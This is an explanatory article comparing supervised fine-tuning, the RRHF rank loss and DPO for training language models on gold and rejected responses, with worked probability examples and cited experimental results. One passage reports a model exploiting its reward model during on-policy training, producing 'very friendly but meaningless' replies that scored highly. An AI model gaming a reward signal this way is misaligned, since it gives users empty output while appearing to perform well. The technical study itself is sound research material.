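# Training language models on rejected responses: rank losses, DPO and fine-tuning on gold answers compared

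## Gold answers, rejected responses and the probability a model gives them

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. At that point it is good at continuing documents but much less reliable at answering questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it again on prompts paired with answers. The simplest form of fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers. Other forms also use bad answers to the same prompts, in order to make those less likely, or at least less likely than the good ones.

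Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the answers it is given, token by token, and does not use bad ones. A rank loss, such as the one in RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback"), penalises the model whenever it scores a worse response above a better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one, and measures the change in each against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. All three methods act on the probability that a model gives to a whole response.

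### The probability of a whole response

A model's direct output is only ever a set of next-token probabilities. The probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule: take the probability of the first token given the prompt, multiply by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and carry on to the end. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, work this through on a toy model of restaurant queries. For "I want English food" the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and the product is about 0.000031. (Their toy model looks back only one word at a time. A large language model conditions each factor on everything so far, but the multiplication is the same.)

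There are five factors for four words because the last one is the probability of stopping there. Without an end symbol, the probabilities would sum to one separately for each length, so responses of different lengths would belong to different distributions.

Products of this kind shrink fast. If the tokens of a 1,000-token response have a typical probability of 0.4, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-398}$, which is smaller than an ordinary double-precision number can hold, so a computer would round it to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of manageable size, and it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $|y|$ for its number of tokens and $\pi$ for the model. The **sequence log-probability** is then

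$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

It is never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the response. The prompt's own tokens don't count towards it.

Because no term in the sum can be positive, every extra token leaves the total where it was or drags it down, and long responses tend to get low totals whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the **length-normalised score**:

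$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

(Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the same number with its sign flipped and the logarithm undone.)

The two scores can rank two responses differently. For example, a four-token reply in which each token has probability 0.5 has a sequence log-probability of −2.77 and a length-normalised score of −0.69. For a twenty-token reply in which each token has probability 0.8, the figures are −4.46 and −0.22. The short reply ranks higher on sequence log-probability because the model is about five times as likely to produce it in full, while the long one ranks higher on the length-normalised score because each of its tokens is easier to predict.

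Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue for scoring a response by the average log-probability of its tokens rather than the sum. If the preferred response is the longer one, a loss built on the sum has to inflate its token probabilities to rank it above the rejected one. When they removed the length normalisation from their own loss, the model drifted towards longer and worse text. They also argue that the average is close to what guides generation. That seems right for beam search, which keeps several partial responses and often compares them by average, but less right for plain sampling, which draws a response with its full product probability, length included. A weak answer can also raise its average by ending in highly predictable boilerplate. RRHF uses the average and DPO uses sums, so the difference matters when comparing them.

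The models tested in two papers gave the better of two responses the higher score only about half the time. The share of pairs in which a model does this is called its ranking accuracy, and guessing gets 50%. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a model called BART to generate candidate summaries of news articles, then picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability in 54.80% of cases. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test on pairs of chatbot replies that people had judged, using the length-normalised score. The base model LLaMA got 45.09%, and Alpaca, which is LLaMA after fine-tuning on instructions and answers, got 45.13%.

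So fine-tuning on answers had changed ranking accuracy by 0.04 points. This is weak evidence, since Alpaca's training answers came from a different source than the test pairs, and human judgements are so noisy that even a model trained specifically to predict them reached only 68.49%. But the explanation Liu and colleagues give for the BART result is plausible here too. Training on a reference answer raises the probability of that answer but doesn't compare other answers with each other, and in use the model is nearly always choosing among other answers.

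### Where good and bad answers come from

A **gold answer** is an answer supplied as correct or exemplary, usually by a human writer or a stronger model. A **preference pair** consists of a prompt and two responses to it, the better of which is the **preferred response** and the worse the **rejected response**.

"Gold" is meant as an absolute label, whereas "preferred" and "rejected" only rank responses against each other, so a preferred response may be poor and a rejected one may be serviceable. In the dialogue dataset that Yuan and colleagues used, an automatic scorer gave the preferred responses an average of −1.24 and the rejected ones −1.48 (higher is better). Before any training on that dataset, Alpaca's own replies averaged −1.18 on the same scorer, slightly better than the preferred responses.

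Gold answers traditionally come from human writers, who are expensive and produce one good answer per prompt, with no other answer to compare it with. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one. Many people who can't write a decent proof can tell which of two proofs is clearer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In the standard procedure they describe, a model generates two responses to a prompt after SFT, and a human labeller says which is better.

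A reward model, a network trained on human choices to score any response, can replace the human labeller. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model called PairRM. They took the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and left out the other three. This method costs little and scales to any number of prompts, but the scorer's errors carry over into the labels. Results improved markedly when they replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model. The 68.49% figure above comes from this kind of scorer, which ranked nearly a third of the test pairs differently from the human choice. Errors are probably rarer between the best and worst of five responses, because the gap in quality is wider. A general-purpose chatbot can also do the scoring. Yuan and colleagues also had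 ChatGPT score responses from four different models, including ChatGPT itself.

Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual tests: whether the final answer matches the known one, and whether generated code passes its test suite. The results don't depend on anyone's taste, which is a great advantage. But a checker can't rank two correct answers, and one that tests only the final answer will pass a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. If every sampled response to a prompt passes, or every one fails, the checker can't supply a pair of one correct and one incorrect response for that prompt.

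A common way to mix these sources is to use a human-written gold answer as the preferred response and one of the model's own incorrect answers as the rejected one.

A second distinction, independent of a response's quality, is who generated it. A response is **on-policy** if it comes from the model being trained and **off-policy** if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, a different model or an old dataset. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that is learning.) An off-policy rejected response may therefore be one the model would almost never produce. Meng and colleagues generated their pairs in a single pass from the model's starting state, so the pairs are on-policy at the first training step and slightly less so at each step after it.

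Staying fully on-policy means generating fresh responses during training. People can't score these fast enough, so the scorer has to be automated. The model also gets many more chances to learn responses that the scorer wrongly rates highly. When Yuan and colleagues refreshed the sampling model every 32 steps, the average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but the replies became what they called "very friendly but meaningless" strings of thanks and offers of further help. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model made the text sensible again, with a reward of −0.86.

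### One prompt, four responses

A very small example helps in following what each training method does. Suppose that a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and that the model can give only four responses. The gold answer explains the scattering of light. Another correct answer explains the same thing in other words. A fluent wrong answer attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. The fourth response is nonsense. Before any training the model gives them these probabilities:

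| Response | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Another correct answer | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Fluent wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | −2.30 |

To keep length out of it, treat each response as a single token, so that the sequence log-probability and the length-normalised score coincide.

Sampling from this model gives a correct answer 40% of the time, but always taking the most probable response gives a wrong answer every time. The gold answer's log-probability is 1.61 lower than that of the fluent wrong answer and equal to that of the nonsense. The other correct answer is three times as probable as the gold one, but nobody supplied it, so a procedure that counts everything except the gold answer as bad could easily pick it as the rejected response.

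The four probabilities sum to one, so any method that lowers one of them must raise at least one other. A real model has an enormous number of possible responses, and training on one of them changes the probabilities of many others because they depend on the same parameters. The example helps keep track of the probabilities but doesn't predict how large any effect will be.

### How rejected responses entered training

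Training against bad text is older than RRHF and DPO. In 2019, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues) tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. In the baseline model, 43% of the short word sequences in a continuation were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The paper added a term $-\log(1-p(c))$ to the usual loss for each unwanted token $c$, which shrinks as the token's probability $p(c)$ falls. A simple rule identified the unwanted tokens, so nobody had to compare two answers. In March 2022, BRIO applied a penalty to whole outputs when the length-normalised scores a summarisation model gave its candidate summaries were out of order. It required a larger score gap between candidates further apart in rank, and accuracy at ranking the best candidate against the worst rose from 54.80% to 79.63%. RRHF applied that loss to human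 preferences in April 2023, but dropped the required gap because tuning it took time and results were good without it. DPO followed in May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model and then optimise the language model against it, and derived a loss that needs only the preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats RRHF and DPO as concurrent responses to the complaint that the reinforcement-learning method was resource-intensive and unstable.

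Given good and bad answers to the same prompts, the simplest option is to discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on problems ranging from toy examples to full-scale language models. It uses the term *negative gradient* for the part of an update that lowers the probability of a particular response. Methods that had a negative gradient or sampled on-policy generally beat methods that only raised the probability of good responses, which surprised the researchers because both kinds learned from the same data. But where the best responses were already likely under the starting model, plain supervised training could do well enough without a negative gradient or on-policy sampling.

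## Fine-tuning on gold answers or on the best sampled answers

A method that uses rejected responses is worth the extra effort only if it beats fine-tuning the same model on good answers alone. It is easy to weaken this baseline by choosing answers poorly or training too long, which makes any alternative look good by comparison.

### One update on the gold answer

The SFT loss is the sequence log-probability of the target response $y$ with its sign flipped:

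$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Differentiating the loss at one position with respect to the logit $z_i$ of token $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i=\text{target}],$$

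where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient. The target's logit therefore rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. The formula takes no account of quality, so a correct alternative and a wrong one with the same probability get the same push downwards.

The table shows the blue-sky example with each response treated as one token, the gold answer as the target and a step size of 1.

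| Response | Before | First change in logit | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.285 | 0.519 |
| Another correct answer | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.258 | 0.177 |
| Fluent wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.352 | 0.220 |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

The chance of sampling a correct answer rises from 40% to 54% and then to 70%, so SFT is working, even though the other correct answer loses probability at both steps. The nonsense response gains a little probability at the first step although its logit falls, because the logits of the two likelier responses fall by more and some of the probability they lose goes to it. Once the gold answer is the most probable response, each further step lowers the probability of all the others.

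The other correct answer starts with 60% of the fluent wrong answer's probability and reaches about 80% of it after two steps, but it never overtakes the wrong answer. SFT pushes the wrong answer down more only because it is more probable, and it pushes the two down almost equally once their probabilities are close. SFT on one gold answer can therefore make that answer very likely and still leave the remaining answers in the wrong order.

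### Why wrong answers can rise too

In a real model, the logits share parameters, so an update that changes one also changes others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of a small update into three factors. The first is the gap between prediction and target, which is the gradient above. The second is the normalisation that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The third measures how similarly two texts depend on the model's parameters. When it is large, an update that raises the probability of one text tends to raise the probability of the other. In their example, training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

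Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses and tracked how the probabilities of other texts changed. The probabilities of rejected responses to the same prompts, and of paraphrases of the preferred responses, rose slightly at first and fell later, while those of the preferred responses kept rising. Their explanation is that updates shrink as the target becomes more probable, which weakens the upward pull on similar texts until the downward push outweighs it. The probabilities of random strings of words, which resemble no answer, fell from the start.

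During fine-tuning, the preferred answer to one training prompt kept becoming more likely even when it followed a different prompt. This may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from the answer to another.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses also rose, and some ended up higher than those of the preferred responses. Hong et al. attribute this to the loss having no penalty on unwanted tokens. But the softmax gradient does lower the logits of the other tokens, so a better explanation seems to be that the preferred and rejected responses are similar. Both are fluent replies to the same prompt, often in much the same style.

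### Ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones

If SFT shifts the probabilities of similar answers in the same direction, a fine-tuned model may be poor at telling good solutions from bad ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, using four LLaMA and Llama 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with explanations. For each training question they then sampled three solutions that reached the correct answer and three that didn't, and compared the length-normalised scores in all nine pairings of a correct solution with an incorrect one.

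The correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one in 68% to 73% of the comparisons on GSM8K, depending on the model, and in about 62% on ECQA. These results are lower than one might expect, since the models had already trained on a reference solution to each of these questions. But the incorrect solutions were the models' own samples, which makes them harder to rank low than errors from other sources.

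Models that ranked better also answered better, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on the two datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues took this as a reason to train the ranking directly. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because they come from only four models, whose ranking accuracies on ECQA were all within 0.7 points of each other. A larger or better-pretrained model could also easily improve at both tasks without one causing the other.

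More recent models show a related weakness. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks. Across different prompts in a benchmark, responses with a higher log-probability were often more likely to be correct, most clearly in mathematics. Among responses to the same prompt, there was no consistent relation, although it tended to be stronger where the model got more of its responses right. The difference probably arises because easy prompts make a response both probable and correct. Choosing between responses to the same prompt is harder, and a rank loss depends on that choice. These results are correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the 70% from 2023, and many of the models had also had post-training beyond SFT.

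Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models with up to 104 billion parameters. They rewrote the options of multiple-choice questions as plain statements and checked whether each model gave the true statement the best length-normalised score. Accuracy improved only slowly with model size, and instruction tuning changed it little, whereas accuracy rose steeply with size when the models were asked the questions directly. But likelihood accuracy rose much as it did for direct answers in a control test that scored the options with the question and its options in the context. So a model that answers well can still rank bare statements poorly, and part of this apparent weakness comes from how the test presents the alternatives.

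Adding rejected responses to the training data doesn't reliably teach a model to rank preferred responses above rejected ones either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most of the leading preference-tuned models it tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets.

### Which good answers to copy

Fine-tuning uses the same loss whether the target is a human gold answer, the preferred response in a pair or the best of several samples. The targets differ in quality and in how closely they resemble what the model already writes.

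A gold answer is useful because it can contain a method or fact that the model would almost never produce unaided, but training on it causes large updates. If the model gives a target token a probability of 0.01, a step of size 1 raises that token's logit by 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. An answer in an unfamiliar style has many improbable tokens, and many of these affect the wording but not the correctness. *SRFT* (2025) found that SFT moved the output probabilities of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B further than reinforcement learning did. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the model improved while moving back towards the original model, which suggests that some of the change made by SFT was unnecessary.

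The preferred response in a pair often comes from a model, so it may be closer to what the trained model would write. But the label only means it was judged better than the other response, so training on it can reinforce a mistake. In the blue-sky example, a labeller who saw only the fluent wrong answer and the nonsense would prefer the fluent wrong answer, and SFT would make that answer more likely.

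When the preferred responses are good, copying them may in theory capture much of what preference training offers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simplified form of DPO, in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model, essentially reduces to SFT on the preferred responses. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs instead, so the result doesn't make the two methods interchangeable, but it is a good reason to include this form of SFT in any comparison.

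**Best-sampled fine-tuning** uses the model's own successes. For each prompt, the developer samples several responses from a frozen copy of the model, scores or checks them, keeps one or more of the best and runs ordinary SFT on what is left. Other names for it are rejection sampling fine-tuning, RFT and RAFT. ("Rejection" here means that the failures are thrown away. They never enter the loss.)

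In the blue-sky example, the model samples the other correct answer three times as often as the gold one, so on average they make up 75% and 25% of the accepted responses. One step of size 1 on that mixture gives the four responses probabilities of 0.119, 0.480, 0.309 and 0.092, in the order of the table. The chance of a correct answer is now 60%, compared with 54% after one step on the gold answer alone, and the most probable response is correct. The logits change less because training reinforces a response the model already tends to write. Tajwar and colleagues found that plain supervised training can be good enough in this setting.

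Fine-tuning on the best sampled answers gets no training examples from prompts where every sample fails. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) used this method on a recommendation task in which the model had to reason and then reorder a list to put the known correct item first. With eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable response to only 1,940 prompts (32%) and an 8-billion-parameter model to 1,912, so about two thirds of the prompts contributed nothing to training.

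The surviving prompts are also the easier ones. With eight independent samples, a prompt that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 98% chance of yielding at least one correct answer, compared with 34% for a prompt that it gets right 5% of the time. More samples help with hard prompts but require more compute. A gold answer can be used when none of the samples is correct.

*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) chooses the best sample by scoring its reasoning, to keep out faulty reasoning. The score is how much the sampled reasoning raises the log-probability of the known correct item over its value given the user's history alone. For each prompt, the method keeps the highest-scoring sample, and only if its score is positive. It then trains on that on-policy reasoning followed by the correct item as the gold answer.

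The results of Zenn and Geiping count against keeping whichever response the model assigns the highest probability, although this would be simpler because it needs no checker. If probability is a poor guide to which of several responses to a prompt is correct, selecting by it will often reinforce wrong answers that the model already gives high probability.

### How far to train, and SFT as learning a reward

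SFT can also go on for too long. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracked interactions, meaning combinations of input words that jointly affect a model's output. In a very short early phase of SFT, the models mainly dropped noisy interactions that cancelled each other out. Further training mostly added patterns that fitted the training data but did not generalise. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that standard SFT on image captions sharply reduced the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The training loss fell at the same time, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed that the model was losing alternatives.

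Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, give a theoretical reason why nothing in SFT holds the model back. They start from a different problem: make the model's behaviour match that of an expert, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. One can solve this by searching for a reward function whose best policy, under the same penalty, behaves like the expert. For any reward $r$, that best policy $\pi$ satisfies

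$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{terms that depend on the start and end states},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reading the formula backwards, any trained model corresponds to a reward, and this is its *implicit reward*. It is high for responses that have become more probable since training began.

If total variation distance is the measure of mismatch with the expert, training amounts to raising $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ on the expert's responses, apart from a term that the derivation treats as constant. The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen, so its term has zero gradient, which leaves the ordinary SFT gradient. On this reading, SFT learns a reward from the gold answers, but the term meant to limit drift from the starting model has no effect on the updates.

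The derivation is not fully rigorous because it replaces a function associated with total variation distance with the identity. This is valid only for values between −½ and ½, and ordinary SFT doesn't keep the implicit reward in that range.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend a lower learning rate for SFT. They cut it from the common value of $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO on each with its settings unchanged. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a reference system, the lower rate raised the length-controlled win rate after SFT alone only slightly, from 5.8% to 6.3% for Llama and from 5.7% to 6.7% for Mistral. The gains after DPO were larger, from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. These results fit the theory, but they could also simply mean that the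 usual learning rate was too high for these models.

They also tried two SFT losses that keep the starting model in the gradient. For Mistral, these gave slightly lower win rates after SFT (6.2% and 6.5%, against 6.7%) but higher win rates after DPO (23.1% and 23.6%, against 21.5%). The pattern was the same for Llama, with smaller gains. A developer who plans to train on preference pairs after SFT therefore can't choose a checkpoint by its SFT score, and has to run the preference training from several checkpoints.

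## The RRHF rank loss with a zero margin

SFT on a single gold answer can leave the other responses in the wrong order, because its loss doesn't compare responses. RRHF keeps an SFT term for the best available response and adds a penalty for every pair in which the model scores the worse response higher.

### From several responses to one loss

RRHF needs several responses to each prompt, and they can come from any source, including the model itself, a stronger model, a person or an old dataset. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used six per prompt. They sampled four from the model before RRHF training. The other two were the preferred and rejected replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where people chose the better of two replies in a dialogue.

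A person or a reward model then gives each response a rating $r_i$. Only the order of the ratings affects training. A pair whose ratings differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose ratings differ by 3, and two responses with the same rating don't form a pair.

During training, the model computes its length-normalised score $s_i$ for each response. For every pair, the rank loss takes the score of the worse response minus the score of the better one, and replaces any negative result with zero. The sum over all pairs is

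$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i>r_j}\max(0,\;s_j-s_i).$$

The total loss adds ordinary SFT on the response with the highest rating, $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}-\sum_{t}\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}).$$

If a prompt has only one response, there are no pairs to rank and only the SFT loss remains. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classifies RRHF as "SFT-like", and Yuan and colleagues implemented it by adding only 30 lines of code to an SFT program. The main practical drawback is memory use, since each step has to process all of a prompt's responses together.

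### Three responses in the wrong order

Suppose the model gives the best, middle and worst responses scores of −1.5, −1.1 and −0.9. The order is backwards, so all three pairs add to the loss. The table compares this case with one where the three scores are equal. It also shows the effect of a margin like the one in BRIO, the earlier summarisation method. Liu and colleagues required the better of two candidates to lead by $\lambda$ times the difference in their ranks. The table uses a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for illustration.

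| Pair | Backwards, zero margin | Backwards, 0.1 per rank | Equal, zero margin | Equal, 0.1 per rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best and worst | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Middle and worst | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total rank loss | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the backwards case with a zero margin, each pair pushes the better response's score up by one unit and the worse response's score down by one unit. The best and worst responses are each in two misordered pairs, so the loss pushes the best response's score up twice and the worst response's score down twice. The middle response gets one push in each direction, and these cancel, though its score may still change because the three responses share the model's parameters. In general, the net upward push on a response is the number of worse responses that outscore it minus the number of better responses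 that it outscores.

The loss pushes equally hard on every pair in the wrong order, whatever the size of the error. The middle and worst responses are out of order by only 0.2, but they get the same push as the best and worst, which are out of order by 0.6. Once a pair is in the right order, the push disappears, however small the gap. A better response at −1.10 and a worse one at −1.11 give a loss of zero, although the model assigns their tokens almost the same probability on average.

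With three equal scores, only the SFT term has any effect. It raises the best response and does nothing to separate the other two.

A positive margin raises the loss in the backwards case from 1.2 to 1.6 but leaves every push unchanged, since all three pairs were already contributing. It changes the pushes only when the scores are nearly or already in order. For example, scores of −0.90, −0.95 and −1.00 for the best, middle and worst responses give a zero-margin loss of 0 but a BRIO loss of 0.2, so training with BRIO keeps widening the gaps.

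Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin to avoid tuning $\lambda$. They don't report a comparison with a nonzero margin, so their results show that a zero margin can work but not that it works better. They also name a second forerunner from summarisation, the 2022 work by Zhao and colleagues on calibrating sequence likelihoods, usually known as SLiC.

A zero margin may be useful when a noisy scorer has placed a decent response second, because the loss stops pushing that response down as soon as it falls behind. The argument for a positive margin is that a small later change in the parameters is less likely to reverse the order.

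The blue-sky example shows what the rank loss adds to SFT. Suppose a checker rates both correct answers 1 and the other two responses 0. The model scores the gold answer 1.61 below the fluent wrong answer and the other correct answer 0.51 below it, so the rank loss is 1.61 + 0.51 = 2.12. The nonsense adds nothing because it scores the same as the gold answer and lower than the other correct one. The checker rates the two correct answers equally, so the gold one serves as the SFT target.

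One step of size 1 then gives these probabilities:

| Response | Before | After one SFT step | After one RRHF step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 0.10 | 0.285 | 0.476 |
| Another correct answer | 0.30 | 0.258 | 0.430 |
| Fluent wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.352 | 0.029 |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.064 |

The chance of a correct answer is now 91%, compared with 54% after the SFT step. Part of the difference is that RRHF makes a larger update, because two misordered pairs add to the SFT term. But the other correct answer has also gained probability and moved well ahead of the fluent wrong one, which never happened with SFT on the gold answer. The rank loss is now zero, so the next step is pure SFT.

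### What the average score leaves out

RRHF compares average log-probabilities per token, so its loss can be zero for a pair even when the worse response has the higher total log-probability. For example, if the better response has 200 tokens averaging −0.5 and the worse one has 20 averaging −0.9, the loss is zero, but the totals are −100 and −18, so the model is far more likely to generate the worse response in full.

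*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that a normalised log-probability no longer corresponds to a strict probability measure. Normalising often makes training more stable, so this isn't a reason to avoid it. But even if a model's average scores rank responses accurately, the model may not usually generate the better kind.

### The balance between ranking and copying

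The rank loss depends only on differences between scores. If every response to a prompt had a score of −9, the loss would be zero, but a typical token in each response would have a probability of about 0.0001, so the model would almost certainly write something else. The SFT term prevents this by keeping the best response probable.

BRIO gives direct evidence that a term of this kind is necessary. When Liu and colleagues trained a version with the ranking term alone, it could no longer generate summaries. It still ranked summaries from another model well, and using it to choose among BART's candidates raised ROUGE-1 (ROUGE computed on single words) from 44.29 to 47.28.

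The SFT term anchors the model more firmly if it sums log-probabilities over tokens than if it averages them. If the best response in the three-response example has 100 tokens, a summed SFT term pushes that response's average score up with a strength of 100, while the rank loss pushes with a strength of 2. An averaged SFT term pushes with a strength of 1, half that of the rank loss.

Yuan and colleagues' formula sums the SFT loss over tokens, which makes RRHF mostly SFT with a small correction for ranking, at least for long responses. But the cross-entropy functions in common training libraries average by default, so a given program may weight the two losses differently. Anyone reusing the method should check whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss before tuning anything else.

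It also affects how to interpret the weights that have been tested. Yuan and colleagues weighted the two terms equally. In preliminary tests, for which they give no figures, weights of 10 and 100 on the rank loss did worse. In BRIO, by contrast, 100 was the best weight tested. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 with no ranking term to 46.01 at a weight of 1 and 47.78 at 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000.

The two results may differ because the tasks differ, or because BRIO's SFT term uses a human-written summary and RRHF's uses the highest-rated response. A gap of this size could also arise if one program sums the SFT term over tokens and the other averages it. For a 100-token response, an averaged SFT term with a rank-loss weight of 1 gives the same balance as a summed SFT term with a weight of 100. Both papers write the term as a sum, so their formulas don't explain the disagreement, but a weight copied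 from one program to another may balance the two losses quite differently.

Wang, Li and colleagues object to the constant gradient weight. They credit RRHF with an implicit constraint, since the loss is zero once the better response scores higher. Until then, the loss lowers the worse response's score with a weight that is always 1. They argue that this weight can be too large and can lower the score further than the response's quality justifies. In their view, the harm from weights of 10 and 100 has the same cause, and the best weight varies from task to task. The objection seems strongest for mathematics problems, where a wrong solution is often mostly correct text with one mistake.

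### No record of the starting model

Every quantity in the RRHF loss comes from the model as it is now. A response with a score of −0.9 has the same effect whether it started at −0.9 or at −3, and the loss contains no penalty for moving away from the starting model. (DPO differs on exactly this point because of its reference model.)

Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF doesn't need such a penalty, because it draws its samples before training starts and never scores new ones. This limits how far the model can exploit the scorer, but the limit covers only the responses in the training set. The probabilities of everything else the model might write can still change, and the loss doesn't measure those changes.

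Leaving out the reference model saves a lot of memory. Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. RRHF needs only one or two models loaded, while PPO needs four: the model being trained, a reference model, a reward model and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect.

### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

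The 2023 experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and a reward model trained on the same dialogues. These models are small and old by now, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the methods. The table gives the average reward of the models' replies, where higher is better.

| Starting model | Before | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
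| Alpaca after SFT on the preferred replies | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF beat PPO from two of the starting points and matched it from Alpaca, where three RRHF runs scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. These runs used diverse beam search, which forces the samples for a prompt to differ. With the same random sampling settings as PPO, RRHF reached −0.96 from Alpaca. SFT on the dataset's preferred replies had lowered Alpaca's score from −1.18 to −1.46 (see the "Before" column).

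LLaMA's reward improved, but the perplexity of its replies, measured with the older language model GPT-2, rose from 20.78 to 67.12, which suggests much less natural text. With ordinary beam search instead of diverse beam search, perplexity was 17.03 and the reward was slightly better, at −1.27, so the loss alone didn't cause the rise in perplexity.

A model can score well on a reward model without giving replies that people prefer, so Yuan and colleagues also asked human judges to compare replies. Against the dataset's preferred replies, RRHF won 59 comparisons, tied 30 and lost 11. Against PPO, it won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. The PPO result is a draw, although they describe it as outperforming PPO, because the difference is only two in a hundred, and pairs of judges gave the same verdict only 57.7% of the time. RRHF clearly beat the dataset's replies, but this is weaker evidence for the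 method than it seems, because Alpaca already scored above those replies before RRHF training and the judges didn't compare the trained model with the original Alpaca.

RRHF and PPO differed most clearly in ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. Alpaca's accuracy rose from 45.13% to 61.75% after RRHF but only to 46.03% after PPO, although both methods produced the same average reward. The rank loss therefore improved ranking, as intended, but PPO's result suggests that a model can learn to write better replies without learning to correctly rank replies it didn't write.

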